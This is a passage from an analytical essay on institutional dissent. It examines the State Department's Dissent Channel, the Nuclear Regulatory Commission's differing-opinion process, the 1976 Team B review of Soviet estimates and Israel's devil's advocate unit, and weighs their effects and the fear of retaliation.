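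The 1977 peak is some evidence for Reinertson's view. Officials under President Jimmy Carter encouraged diplomats to use the channel, or at least didn't stigmatise them for it, and use went up. Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, sent as many as a dozen of that year's messages, but even without his there would have been at least 16, nearly twice the long-run average.

### What became of the messages

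The most famous dissent message is older than the formal channel. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, let his staff send a telegram urging the Nixon administration to act against the Pakistani army's killings in East Pakistan. Nixon, who was friendly with Pakistan's president and wanted Pakistan's help with his China policy, kept his policy on Pakistan and pressed Secretary of State Rogers to recall Blood to Washington. The staff had also predicted that a new country would emerge, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh by the end of the year. Berndt and Holzer credit the telegram with winning support inside the department and helping to bring about the Dissent Channel.

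In 2016, 51 diplomats used the State Department's dissent channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government. Secretary of State John Kerry met several of them, and the press reported that he sympathised with their argument, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The channel had worked as its designers intended, but American policy didn't change. Kerry could take the argument to the president, who made the decision.

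About 1,000 employees signed a message in January 2017 against President Donald Trump's ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. The message was hard to keep confidential among so many people, and it leaked. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said the dissenters "should either get with the program or they can go". The message did not change the policy. Its main author, Bethany Milton, told POGO that nobody retaliated against her, but that she knew one person who she believed had suffered for it and chose to retire.

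In July 2021 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul warned through the State Department's dissent channel that the Afghan government might collapse as American forces withdrew. It fell a month later. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, told the Senate that year that what he read in the channel had affected his thinking and his actions. Outsiders could not easily check this because the department resisted giving Congress the cable. In Just Security's *The State Department Should Provide Congress the Dissent Channel Cable*, a former diplomat who had helped organise three evacuations argued for releasing it with the names removed, because officials who expect later scrutiny will take dissent more seriously. Ambassador Dan Fried had argued against release in order to protect the channel. Confidentiality protects diplomats who write dissent messages, but it also makes it safer for officials to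 ignore them.

The 2025 cable against dismantling USAID had even less visible effect on the decision. It warned that ending foreign aid programmes would endanger national security and worsen humanitarian crises, but the government dismantled the agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), which the diplomats' union publishes, credits the cable with prompting congressional inquiries. The union gave ten officers an award for the cable. One, Eric Burkett, said he was proud to have objected "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". Another, Andrea Capellán, said the secretary of state had publicly denied the cable existed.

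A few messages had more effect. Bird describes one from Panama requesting signs to warn American travellers about a dangerous highway, and the signs were put up. Another led Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to reconsider voting to seat the Khmer Rouge's delegation at the United Nations, but the department's Asia specialists persuaded him to return to his original position. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes complained that overlapping offices were confusing American policy in Afghanistan and Pakistan. His message reached the secretary, and the Obama administration reportedly planned to close one of those offices.

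The largest success attributed to the channel is the 1995 Dayton Accords, which ended the war in Bosnia. According to the Congressional Research Service, some credit a 1992 dissent message with helping to prompt the accords. But the war continued for three years after the message, and the massacre at Srebrenica and NATO's bombing campaign probably did far more to change American policy.

Dissent messages have most clearly succeeded on matters the State Department could largely settle itself, such as road signs and overlapping offices. The messages on East Pakistan, Syria, the travel ban and USAID all challenged presidential policies. A channel that ends with the secretary of state can correct the secretary's mistakes, but it probably has much less influence on decisions made in the White House.

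### Gradual influence or a safety valve

Berndt and Holzer argue that the channel's influence is often gradual. Messages feed into policy discussions already under way, lead officials to adjust a policy's timing, or affect how leaders think about the same problem years later. This is plausible, since even the mistaken dissenters in Nemeth's experiments made other people think more widely. But the claim is very hard to disprove, because most policies change eventually, and a supporter of the channel can credit an old message whenever one does. The recent examples that might support the claim are still classified.

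Critics see the State Department's channel as a safety valve that lets staff release their frustration without affecting policy. Hannah Gurman, who wrote a book on dissent in the department, makes this case in *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, published in The Nation. Nixon wanted to fire dissenters, but his administration chose to give them an official outlet, partly to stop leaks. William Macomber, the official behind the reform, said he believed in the right to dissent but added, "we want to keep it in the house." Gurman finds that few of the hundreds of messages sent since then directly affected the policies they opposed.

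Some diplomats had held the same view long before she wrote. In 1984 a working group of the Open Forum complained to colleagues that the channel was "merely a management tool" for venting pressure, and that the secretary never saw the messages. Bird, who reported the complaint, wrongly concluded that the channel was dying; diplomats sent roughly 280 more messages by 2017.

The replies dissenters receive are the best evidence for the safety-valve view. POGO found that these replies commonly did not address the dissenters' arguments, and several former employees said that recent replies might only repeat existing policy. Joseph Cassidy challenged the American political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion and doesn't recall getting a formal reply. Long afterwards, members of the planning staff told him that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the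 tracks". If a panel had judged his argument on its merits, it would at least have had to acknowledge that merit at the time.

A channel that officials created to prevent leaks can still carry useful information. It has been rather poor at preventing leaks lately, since the Syria and travel-ban messages both reached the newspapers. The more serious worry, as with a token devil's advocate, is that leaders may point to the channel as proof that they listen, and staff who have sent a message may feel that they have done all they can.

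### Why a clean test is difficult

The channel looks ineffective because its rules reserve it for disagreements that ordinary discussion has failed to settle. Suppose diplomats disagree with 100 decisions, and leaders change 40 of them after the usual memos and meetings. Nine of the remaining 60 disputes reach the channel, and leaders change one of those decisions. Dissent succeeds 11% of the time in the channel but 41% of the time overall. Someone who read only the channel's files would badly underestimate how often dissent changes decisions.

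The messages that outsiders know about are also unrepresentative. A diplomat whose advice the secretary quietly accepted has no reason to leak it, so leaked messages are more likely to be failures. Widely signed messages on controversial subjects also leak more easily. Awards bias the sample in other ways, because a prize committee looks for courage or an impressive result. The union that gives the awards doesn't receive dissent messages, so it cannot choose from all of them.

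A change of policy is not always an improvement, either. In 1994 diplomats in Dublin opposed a US visa for Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, the political arm of the Irish Republican Army. Just Security cites this as a dissent that the department had good grounds to reject.

Older messages could support a better test. In 2018, after a lawsuit, the department began releasing messages from the channel's early decades. Berndt and Holzer find some of them prescient, for example on Zaire's ruler Mobutu and on the end of martial law in Poland. But hundreds of messages would be expected to include a few good predictions even if the writers were guessing. Researchers would have to score every prediction in the files and compare the results with those for the department's ordinary reports from the same time. This would show whether dissenters were right, but not whether their messages changed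 anyone's mind.

### Fear of retaliation

The Foreign Service dismisses officers who are not promoted within a set period. Promotion depends on evaluations and good assignments, so a resentful superior can hurt a dissenter without mentioning the dissent.

Purcell's case shows how little protection the rules gave. His embassy would not forward his reports on Australian trade unions in the normal way, so he sent them through the Dissent Channel. He then received the lowest rating of his career, and a new ambassador asked for his transfer. He retired at the end of 1977. A grievance board later ruled that his superiors had penalised him for using the channel, and it removed the ratings from his file. According to Bird, the board declined to reprimand the two ambassadors because they were political appointees and had no personnel folders in which to record a reprimand.

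In the Dublin case, the inspector general found that the ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, had retaliated against two of the dissenters. The secretary of state formally reprimanded her, but she kept her post. In the few confirmed cases that are public, POGO found little sign that anyone had held the retaliators to account.

Dissent doesn't always ruin a career. Thomas Boyatt lost his job as head of Cypriot affairs at the State Department within days of criticising American policy there in 1974, but he later became ambassador to two countries. The Nation notes that the department dismissed remarkably few dissenters and promoted many to senior posts. Successful dissenters are easier to find and remember than those who left early, so these accounts may understate the harm to careers.

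Nobody knows how common retaliation is. The inspector general doesn't separately track complaints that involve the channel, and told POGO in 2020 that investigators had not substantiated the two most recent formal allegations, from 2014 and 2015. The small number of confirmed cases could mean that the ban on retaliation works, or that staff are too frightened to send messages. The earlier calculation suggests that a leader can learn very little from the silence of frightened staff.

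### The channel in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the State Department began to rate employees on their "fidelity" to the administration, according to *At the Breaking Point* (2025) by the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union and professional body. Evaluations affect promotion, so fidelity has in effect become a criterion for it. Even if supervisors still may not cite a dissent message in an evaluation, they could give its author a low mark for fidelity.

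New diplomats may not know that the dissent channel exists. Orientation training no longer mentions it, according to Raw Story's *US diplomacy faces 'crisis' as morale plummets under Trump*, which summarises a New York Times report. Staff can find the rules themselves, but leaving the channel out of training does not encourage them to use it.

In October 2026, news outlets reported that officials had asked candidates for promotion whom they voted for in the last three presidential elections. The State Department denied this. In *The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate*, The Steady State (2026) called for an inquiry on behalf of more than 450 former national security officials. Even if the reports are false, they could frighten people who believe them.

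AFSA's surveys suggest that many diplomats are unhappy. Of more than 2,100 members who responded in 2025, 98% reported lower morale since January, and 77% called the fidelity rating a major or moderate concern. AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026) drew on 1,061 responses, and 97% of respondents said morale at their workplace had declined (Heckman, 2026, *Shrinking diplomatic workforce fears career expertise being sidelined by political leadership*).

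These percentages describe only the diplomats who chose to answer. The union asked over 6,000 members in 2025, and about a third replied, according to McBrien, Dinkelman and Patja (2026), in *The U.S. Foreign Service at a 'Breaking Point,' with John Dinkelman*, a Lawfare podcast. Suppose 2,100 out of 6,000 answered and 98% of them reported lower morale. The true share among all those asked could then be anywhere from 34%, if none of the people who didn't answer had lower morale, to 99%, if all of them did. The lower figure is very unlikely, but the survey alone cannot rule it out, and more responses wouldn't fix the problem if the same sort of people kept answering.

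Dinkelman, the union's president, called the results reliable. The union is also in a dispute with the administration, which ended the union's collective bargaining rights in 2025. The government stopped its annual staff survey that year, so there is no official figure to compare with the union's. The number of responses fell by half in 2026. A smaller workforce, fear of answering or a lack of interest in a second survey could explain some of the drop.

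In 2026, some respondents said that reports from embassies had to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news was going unreported. These comments are more relevant than the findings on low morale, since people with low morale may still be willing to dissent. They can't show how common the problem is. But where it exists, a dissent channel will not fix it, because senior officials need honest everyday reporting to judge whether a dissenter has a point.

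### The nuclear regulator's process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees nuclear power plants. In 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, it created a process for filing a "differing professional opinion", which the NRC defines as a position that differs from an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy issue. Unlike a dissenting diplomat, an engineer who files such an opinion gets a formal investigation.

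In the process POGO describes, a programme manager sets up a panel of at least three people with relevant expertise, if possible from outside the chains of command of those involved. One member is supposed to come from a list the dissenter suggests. The panel writes a summary of the issues, which all parties approve, and then examines documents and interviews staff. It sends its report to the dissenter and to a senior official, who decides the matter. An employee who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations.

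| | State Department Dissent Channel | NRC differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | US citizen employees | Employees and contractors |
| Who examines the dissent | The secretary's Policy Planning Staff | A panel with expertise in the subject |
| What the dissenter receives | A reply | The panel's report and a written decision |
| Appeal | None | To the executive director, for employees |
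| Publication | Secret, apart from leaks and old files | At the dissenter's request, if management agrees |
| Average use | Almost 9 a year, 1972–2017 | A little over 3 a year, 2010–2018 |

In 2006 the NRC added a second route, the non-concurrence process, which lets staff object to a draft before the agency takes a final position. Staff used it almost 15 times a year between 2010 and 2018. Together, the two routes drew about twice as many objections a year as the State Department's channel, although the NRC has only a small fraction of the State Department's staff. People may prefer to object while a document is still a draft. Managers can also change their minds more easily before they have announced a decision.

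POGO reports that it is not uncommon for the NRC's two dissent processes to lead to changed or clarified policies. In 2019, for example, an employee objected to how the agency handled an issue about reactor fuel. The agency rejected the objection at first, but clarified its policies and processes after he appealed. The executive director thanked him and said that several important changes would follow.

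Part of this success may come from the subject matter. Engineers can often settle a dispute about reactor fuel with calculations or tests. A similar panel could examine whether the Afghan government was likely to fall within weeks, but experts could not determine how much risk a president should accept to end a war. The panel's independence is also limited, because agency officials still make the decision and hear the appeal.

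Some staff still fear retaliation despite the better procedure. In a 2016 survey of people who had filed a differing professional opinion, every respondent reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings or lost career opportunities. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had used the non-concurrence process said they received a worse performance rating because of it. A wider survey of the agency's staff in 2015 found that 20% did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

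The first two figures are alarming but come from few people. At a little over three opinions a year, a decade would provide only about 30 people to survey, and those with a grievance may be more likely to respond. The surveys also record what people believed had happened to them. Someone who files a formal objection may already be on bad terms with a supervisor and might have received the worse rating anyway. The staff-wide figure is more reliable, but it covers all ways of raising concerns, not just the formal processes.

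Some of the managers' remarks help explain the fear. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC manager who filed an opinion himself, reported hearing executives call such opinions "nuclear bombs" and say that managers who filed them made staff distrust management. The NRC lets dissenters stay anonymous by acting through a surrogate, but this may not help a specialist whose colleagues can guess who wrote the objection. POGO's *New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short* recommends that other agencies adopt anonymity, appeals and published figures on use and retaliation, in many cases following the NRC's example. The NRC's surveys suggest that staff could still be afraid even if agencies did all this. Appeals and publication make an objection harder to ignore, but do much less to stop a manager from excluding its author from later projects.

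The NRC's process is also slow. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days instead of the recommended 120. In 2018 an internal review proposed 20 changes, including making panels smaller and letting the deciding official skip the panel when a longer review seemed unnecessary. The agency planned to adopt all of them.

In March 2026 the NRC revised the system again. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency wants to spend much less time on each differing view without weakening safety, as part of a wider effort to license reactors more efficiently. Both routes still exist. A faster process might make managers less hostile to dissenters, since each case would take less of their time. But most dissenters in a 2018 survey cared more that the process was effective than that it was fast, and a panel with less time may miss problems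 that a slower one would find.

The revision came while the NRC was rewriting many of its safety rules, when staff might have more objections than usual. In a letter dated September 18, 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC's chairman to justify the new rules and hand over all non-concurrences filed during the overhaul. Because the agency keeps such objections as formal records, senators can ask to see what its experts said even if they know nothing about a particular dispute.

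## The 1976 Team B exercise

A dissent channel relies on staff who are willing to object, while competitive analysis brings in a rival team. In 1976 the US government tried competitive analysis on one of its most sensitive documents, the annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The intelligence agencies wrote the official version, and groups of outsiders known as Team B used the same secret evidence to challenge it. The main account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

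### The advisory board's complaint

The agencies had a poor forecasting record. In 1960 they predicted up to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1963, but the Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers. In 1964 they erred in the other direction, predicting 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, when the Soviet Union had 1,371. These figures come from *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter that Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and arms negotiator, wrote for a CIA volume.

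The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of business executives, retired officers and public figures, thought the estimates still understated Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed a competitive analysis to President Gerald Ford. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, suggested, with the support of every agency head, that the board first examine an estimate already under way. Pipes, the historian who led the exercise's most controversial panel, writes in his defence of it, *Team B* (1986), that Colby objected to outsiders "second-guessing" his staff. Colby offered an internal review of the agencies' record on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives.

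The board found weaknesses in the estimate and repeated its proposal in April 1976, after George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby. The internal review had also gone badly for the agencies, and Lionel Olmer, the board's executive secretary, later said it was so damning that Bush had no choice but to accept. By June Bush had agreed to let outsiders take part, under his own authority.

Three outside teams took part, one for each subject of the internal review. All three could use the same data as the official estimators, Team A. But Team A had started earlier and was writing a much broader document, while each outside team had one question to answer and an existing text to criticise.

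### Choosing the objectives panel

Bush chose Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, to lead the panel on Soviet objectives. Its nine other members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence; Daniel Graham, a retired general who had just stepped down as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, a young official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The others were two more generals, two ambassadors, a RAND analyst and a strategy professor.

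The panel's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA has since declassified, states that the members were deliberately chosen from analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official consensus. It is less clear who chose them. The Senate committee found that advisory board members took an active part, but Pipes insists that he had never met any of them before and that he picked his own colleagues with Bush's approval. The CIA rejected two of his candidates.

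The panel's agreement on a sombre view was almost worthless as evidence, no matter who chose its members. If 30% of qualified experts held that view, the chance that ten picked at random would all hold it would be about 6 in a million, so unanimity in a random panel would be very informative. But ten people picked for holding the view will agree whether it is right or wrong. They may be entirely sincere, and their arguments can still be informative, but their verdict is no more informative than that of an assigned devil's advocate.

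Pipes had asked CIA officials whether he should judge between competing views or argue for an alternative. They told him that if he disagreed with the estimate, he should make the strongest case he could. Minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) show that on 18 August the members agreed to write a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Staff ordered the panel's library of documents after the meeting.

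Pipes later denied that the panel had reached its conclusions before studying the evidence. The minutes don't prove him wrong, because members such as Graham must have already known the earlier estimates well. But the panel began by agreeing on what was wrong with the estimates and then had twelve weeks to write its case against them, so its members were unlikely to change their minds.

Team B's members did disagree about some things. At a meeting in September, Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and that deterrence was a fringe benefit. John Vogt, a retired air force general, thought the Soviets would rather avoid war and wanted forces strong enough to make the United States reluctant to use its own. Pipes recalls heated exchanges over the final part of the report, which for a time seemed to need separate majority and minority statements. The members edited it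 until they reached a consensus. Team A's estimate, by contrast, included sharp dissents from the State Department and the military services.

### What the panel concluded

In its report, Team B argued that the official estimators relied too heavily on "hard" data, such as satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which revealed what weapons the Soviet Union had but not what its leaders wanted. Understanding their aims required "soft" evidence from Soviet history, politics and military writing. Team B claimed that because the estimators neglected this evidence, they fell back on "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place.

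In the most important example, the panel thought the estimators had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war if each can destroy the other even after being attacked. The panel thought those leaders believed a nuclear war could be fought and won, wanted superiority over the United States, and might pose a threat that peaked as early as 1980 to 1983.

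The panel also said that the estimators missed the combined effect of the Soviet buildup because they examined each weapon separately. It suspected them of playing down the threat because alarming estimates would have been awkward for détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, and for the talks on limiting nuclear arms.

### The confrontation and the leaks

The two sides exchanged drafts in late October and met at CIA headquarters on 5 November. Howard Stoertz, who led Team A, sat at the back and let his junior staff begin. Pipes remembers that some were barely out of graduate school, and that one sat with his mouth open, unable to speak, when a Team B member asked him a question. Pipes was on the winning side, but the Senate committee also criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists against "prestigious and articulate" opponents. An analyst's failure to answer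 generals and professors is very weak evidence about Soviet missiles.

Accounts differ on how much Team B changed the official estimate. On 2 December, Pipes listened "with mounting disbelief" as Team A presented the advisory board with a revised estimate that he thought agreed with his panel on all essentials. The New York Times reported that Team B had turned the estimate around 180 degrees, but the Senate committee called this incorrect. Garthoff thinks that some CIA statements on Soviet objectives became more cautious but that no significant changes followed. Where later estimates seemed to reflect Team B's points about weapons, he attributes this to new evidence.

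The estimates had begun to change before Team B existed. The 1974 edition discussed whether the Soviet Union wanted a useful form of superiority, and the military services argued in a dissent that it did. Pipes and Garthoff, who agree on little else, both describe Team B as strengthening a minority that was already inside the agencies. Outsiders can be useful in this way even when they bring no new facts. Because the agencies already contained this minority, Team A was not a very good example of an insular group.

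The Boston Globe revealed the exercise on 20 October, while the panel was still working. At a meeting on 2 December, Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would be used to discredit the panel. The New York Times put the story on its front page on 26 December. Pipes gave the Times reporter a short interview, but says he did so only after a senior CIA official confirmed speaking to the reporter and encouraged Pipes to do the same. Investigators never established who had leaked the information.

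The leaks did a good deal of harm. The report itself stayed secret, so commentators argued over fragments of it. Many people took the exercise for a plot to stop President-elect Jimmy Carter, who had promised to pursue arms talks and cut the defence budget. The timing doesn't support that theory, since the advisory board had made its proposal in August 1975, more than a year before Carter's election.

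### The Senate report and its three dissenters

The Senate committee examined the procedure and did not try to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union. It judged that having outside experts review the estimates was legitimate and could have improved earlier ones. It praised the two technical teams, whose meetings with the official analysts involved give-and-take and led to a constructive contribution.

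The committee judged the objectives panel much more harshly. It said the panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion" and that its make-up had predetermined the result. The panel also spent much of its time criticising old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the new one. Supervision was "fairly loose". The committee found some useful technical criticism in the panel's work, but little give-and-take on the larger questions. It recommended that outside reviews continue, with broadly representative panels and stricter monitoring by whoever commissions them.

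Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that any department could already dissent from all or part of an estimate, and that the Defence Department had more people on Team A than the CIA did.

Despite complaints of one-sidedness, Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with earlier estimates, because the exercise was meant to find out why those estimates had been misleading. A similar exercise in 1962, he wrote, should have used analysts who had doubted the "missile gap". In his view, people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it unrepresentative, and the fair test is how well each side predicts events.

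Moynihan is right that a one-sided critic can be useful. The Church's promoter of the faith was one-sided too, but he argued before a judge. A panel of advocates needs a neutral audience more than a balanced panel does, and Team B's sponsor provided neither a balanced panel nor a neutral audience. The advisory board that heard the final presentations had earlier complained about the estimates, and by Pipes's account it asked only a few perfunctory questions.

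Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He also disputed Hart's picture of open disagreement inside the agencies, saying that until recently dissents had appeared only in "little footnotes". He wrote that for ten years the estimates of Soviet programmes had seemed out of touch with reality, and the missile forecasts of the 1960s support that claim.

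Pipes also attacked the independence of the Senate's inquiry. Its principal drafter, Harold Ford, had recently retired from the CIA and later went back to work there. According to Pipes, Ford relied mainly on John Paisley, the CIA's liaison with the panel, and the first draft accused panel members of conspiring with the board and leaking to the press. The committee let Pipes, Nitze and Graham read the draft and revised it after they objected. If Pipes is right about Ford, the Senate chose a reviewer loyal to one side, which is a version of the mistake it criticised. But the Senate's central finding doesn't depend on Ford, because Team B's own report describes how its members were chosen.

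### The weapons forecasts

Garthoff judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong, and that the errors always exaggerated the danger.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| Mobile missiles | The Soviets could quickly convert medium-range SS-20s into intercontinental SS-16s | They deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
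| Submarine detection | The Soviets might already have deployed a system that did not rely on sound | No such threat appeared |
| Civil defence | No reason to doubt that the Soviets could hold casualties to an acceptable level | The CIA estimated about 40 million immediate casualties even after full sheltering and evacuation |
| Military spending | The civilian economy was not holding back nuclear forces and was unlikely to | Growth in defence spending averaged about 2% a year from 1976, with almost none in weapons purchases |

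Team B's wording was often more careful than its critics suggest. Garthoff says it estimated that the Soviet Union would field a mobile missile defence system, but Team B wrote only that mobile components, combined with existing air defences, "could produce" a significant capability. It also conceded that one could argue that the Backfire was meant only for targets in Europe and China, which turned out to be true. The panel was right that the SS-20 could be converted, which nobody in the intelligence agencies disputed, but it wrongly supposed that the Soviets would keep producing and concealing the parts to do it.

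Team B's weakest argument was about submarines. American missile submarines were valuable because the Soviets couldn't find them, and according to the official estimate, the Soviets had little chance of learning to do so within ten years. Team B noted that the Soviets had spent heavily on research on detecting submarines, and wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might have deployed a system that American intelligence had missed.

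Finding no sign of a hidden system cannot, by itself, make its existence more likely. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the Soviets had such a system, and American intelligence would have spotted it half the time. Finding no sign of it should then lower the chance to about 5%. If the system was impossible to spot, the chance would stay at 10%. Heavy spending with no visible result could also mean that the research had failed.

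The panel reasonably urged caution about forecasting ten years of failure, since American experts poorly understood some of the technologies involved. Team B admitted that it couldn't make a better forecast without a thorough review, and asked for one by scientists of "indisputable neutrality". That was good advice, and Team B's own members should have been chosen by the same standard.

The official estimators did not do well either. Garthoff, drawing on a 1989 CIA review of the agency's forecasts, reports that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces. Until 1982 the CIA also thought that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4% to 5% a year. The board's complaint was therefore justified for the 1960s but out of date by 1976. When an official forecast is already too high, moving it towards the critics' even higher forecast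 makes it less accurate.

### Whether the panel was right about doctrine

Team B has a much better case on how the Soviet military thought about nuclear war. Pipes argued that Soviet military journals, which were strictly censored and therefore reflected official views, discussed how to win a nuclear war and ignored mutual assured destruction. Soviet defence programmes supported his argument. Mutual assured destruction requires each side to leave itself open to attack, yet the Soviet Union invested in air defence, civil defence and a missile defence system around Moscow. Pipes complained that hardly anyone in the public argument over his panel's motives asked whether it was right.

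People inside the government partly agreed with him. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft review by the staff that served all the intelligence agencies, examined estimates going back to 1960 and upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. It concluded that Moscow had "toyed with" assured destruction under Nikita Khrushchev but dropped it in the mid-1960s, and that analysts could have seen this from evidence they already had. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (2023), an online summary of what appears to be the official estimate of January 1977, lists the Soviet rejection of mutual assured destruction as a point on which the agencies agreed.

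The same staff review described Team B's alternative as "asserted, not documented". It also rejected the suggestion that analysts had shaded their estimates to suit policy, and attributed the mistaken missile forecasts to ordinary errors of analysis. Still, it found the criticism disturbing enough to call for corrective action. Another CIA memorandum, commenting on the review, discussed a new study of Soviet objectives and said it would probably have to include outside scholars. Perhaps the best argument for the exercise is that a one-sided panel exposed a real weakness in method, which officials who disliked its conclusions could see.

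Garthoff rejects even the claim about doctrine, and calls it "demonstrably untrue" that there was no evidence of Soviet leaders accepting mutual assured destruction. Part of this disagreement comes from treating two separate questions as one. The first is whether Soviet officers planned to win a nuclear war if it came, and the evidence that they did is strong. The second is whether political leaders expected to come out of such a war well enough to take greater risks. A government can plan to win a war that its leaders believe would be a catastrophe. It would build shelters and study how to strike first whether or not its leaders expected to come out well, so those activities are weak evidence of what they expected.

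On the second question, later evidence goes against Team B. Garthoff knows of no sign that Soviet leaders ever believed they could survive and win a nuclear war. In 1981, within the period when the panel thought the threat might peak, Soviet intelligence began an unparalleled alert for a surprise American attack, which lasted for much of the decade. The alert suggests that Soviet leaders were afraid, whereas Team B had written that insecurity played a much smaller part in Russian thinking than people supposed.

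Pipes sees American policy's shift toward his views as vindication. In 1980 President Carter approved a nuclear strategy that put more weight on fighting a long war, and Ronald Reagan's administration went further. But these changes are evidence of what American officials believed, and those officials were relying on estimates that overstated Soviet progress. NIPP's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, excerpts that the defence think tank reprinted in 2025, praises the panel for exposing errors that persist in American intelligence. The excerpts leave out the sentence about how the panel's members were selected.

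Anne Cahn's 1998 history, *Killing Detente: The Right Attacks the CIA*, which Garthoff recommends, places the exercise in a wider campaign against détente. A good deal of evidence supports this. Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against the next arms treaty, and Pipes joined its executive committee in early 1977. Pipes replies that the truth of a claim does not depend on the motives of the person making it. He is right, and a hostile motive would not have made the forecast of 500 bombers a bad one. But few readers could check the secret evidence, so they had to decide how far to trust the people who had read it, and the way the panel was chosen matters a great deal to that decision.

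### Three teams, one experiment

The three outside teams allow a comparison that most historical cases lack. They had the same sponsor, worked in the same months and had access to the same secrets, yet the Senate committee found the work of two teams constructive and that of the third largely predetermined. It is therefore hard to blame the third team's problems on outside review itself, CIA hostility or lack of access.

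The technical teams differed from the objectives panel in at least two ways, however. Their questions were narrower, about missile accuracy and low-altitude air defence, while the panel had to judge what foreign leaders wanted. The CIA also found it easy to staff the technical teams with specialists, whereas the panel's members came from one side of a political argument. Either difference could explain the result. A measurement can settle an argument about a guidance system, but no photograph could show what the Soviet leadership intended, so even a balanced panel might have reproduced the existing split between the State Department and the air force.

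The CIA's minutes suggest that the question each team was given mattered at least as much as the selection of its members. At a joint meeting on 9 September, the accuracy team said that Soviet guidance instruments were better than the estimate stated, and the air defence team thought that American bombers would have great difficulty getting through. Both teams were already leaning towards a more alarming view, as the objectives panel was, but they still had productive discussions with Team A.

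A productive discussion can still reach a wrong answer. The Senate committee praised the technical teams for how they argued, without knowing whether they were right. Garthoff lists exaggerated missile accuracy among Team B's errors, and that claim probably came from the accuracy team, since the objectives report refers readers to that team's work. The official estimates also exaggerated accuracy from 1977 to 1980, though Garthoff attributes this to new missile tests and not to Team B.

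The two teams disagreed fiercely about how fast Soviet power was growing, but neither asked how long the Soviet Union could keep going. Ten years after Team B warned of Soviet military challenges to the West, Mikhail Gorbachev was leading a weakening Soviet Union towards disarmament. Garthoff thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C".

Team B proposed that the government repeat the experiment about every second year, with different outsiders each time and reports that would go straight to the president without review or revision. The Senate committee wanted the outsiders to be more varied and more closely supervised. Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977, and according to Pipes the competitive analyses that followed were smaller and stayed inside the agencies. Nobody appears to have put the question about Soviet objectives to a balanced panel with the same access and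 the same twelve weeks, which would have helped to separate the effect of the question from the effect of how the members were selected.

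## Other red teams and outside expert reviews

Team B disbanded after twelve weeks of work, while Israel has kept a permanent unit of official critics for half a century. Other governments and agencies have tried several other kinds of critics. Useful points of comparison are who picked the critics, what evidence they saw, whether anyone had to answer them, and what changed as a result.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

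In October 1973, Egypt and Syria started the Yom Kippur War with a surprise attack on Israel. The Agranat Commission investigated and put much of the blame on Aman, the military intelligence directorate, having dominated strategic analysis. According to Roll's *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (2025), the commission wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser, the foreign ministry and the Mossad (the foreign intelligence service) to have stronger analysts, and Aman to keep to military questions. Aman resisted, the politicians had other concerns, and most of the reforms were never firmly established.

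One change that lasted was a small unit inside Aman that challenges Aman's own estimates. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view. The commission had wanted strong rivals to Aman, but the unit's staff worked for Aman's director.

Yosef Kuperwasser ran Aman's research division, the unit's main target, until 2006. His *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) describes the critics as experienced officers whom the analysts respect. They criticize the division's papers and also write about sudden changes for the worse that nobody else expects. Their memos go straight to the director's office and to all major decision-makers, but he doesn't mention any requirement that the recipients reply.

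Any analyst may also write a "different opinion" memo, and Kuperwasser, who headed the analysts' division, says that senior officers don't criticise those who do. Analysts seldom write one, and he suggests this may be because the official estimate already includes their views. Fear would explain the shortage of memos equally well, as with the State Department's channel, and frightened analysts were unlikely to tell him so.

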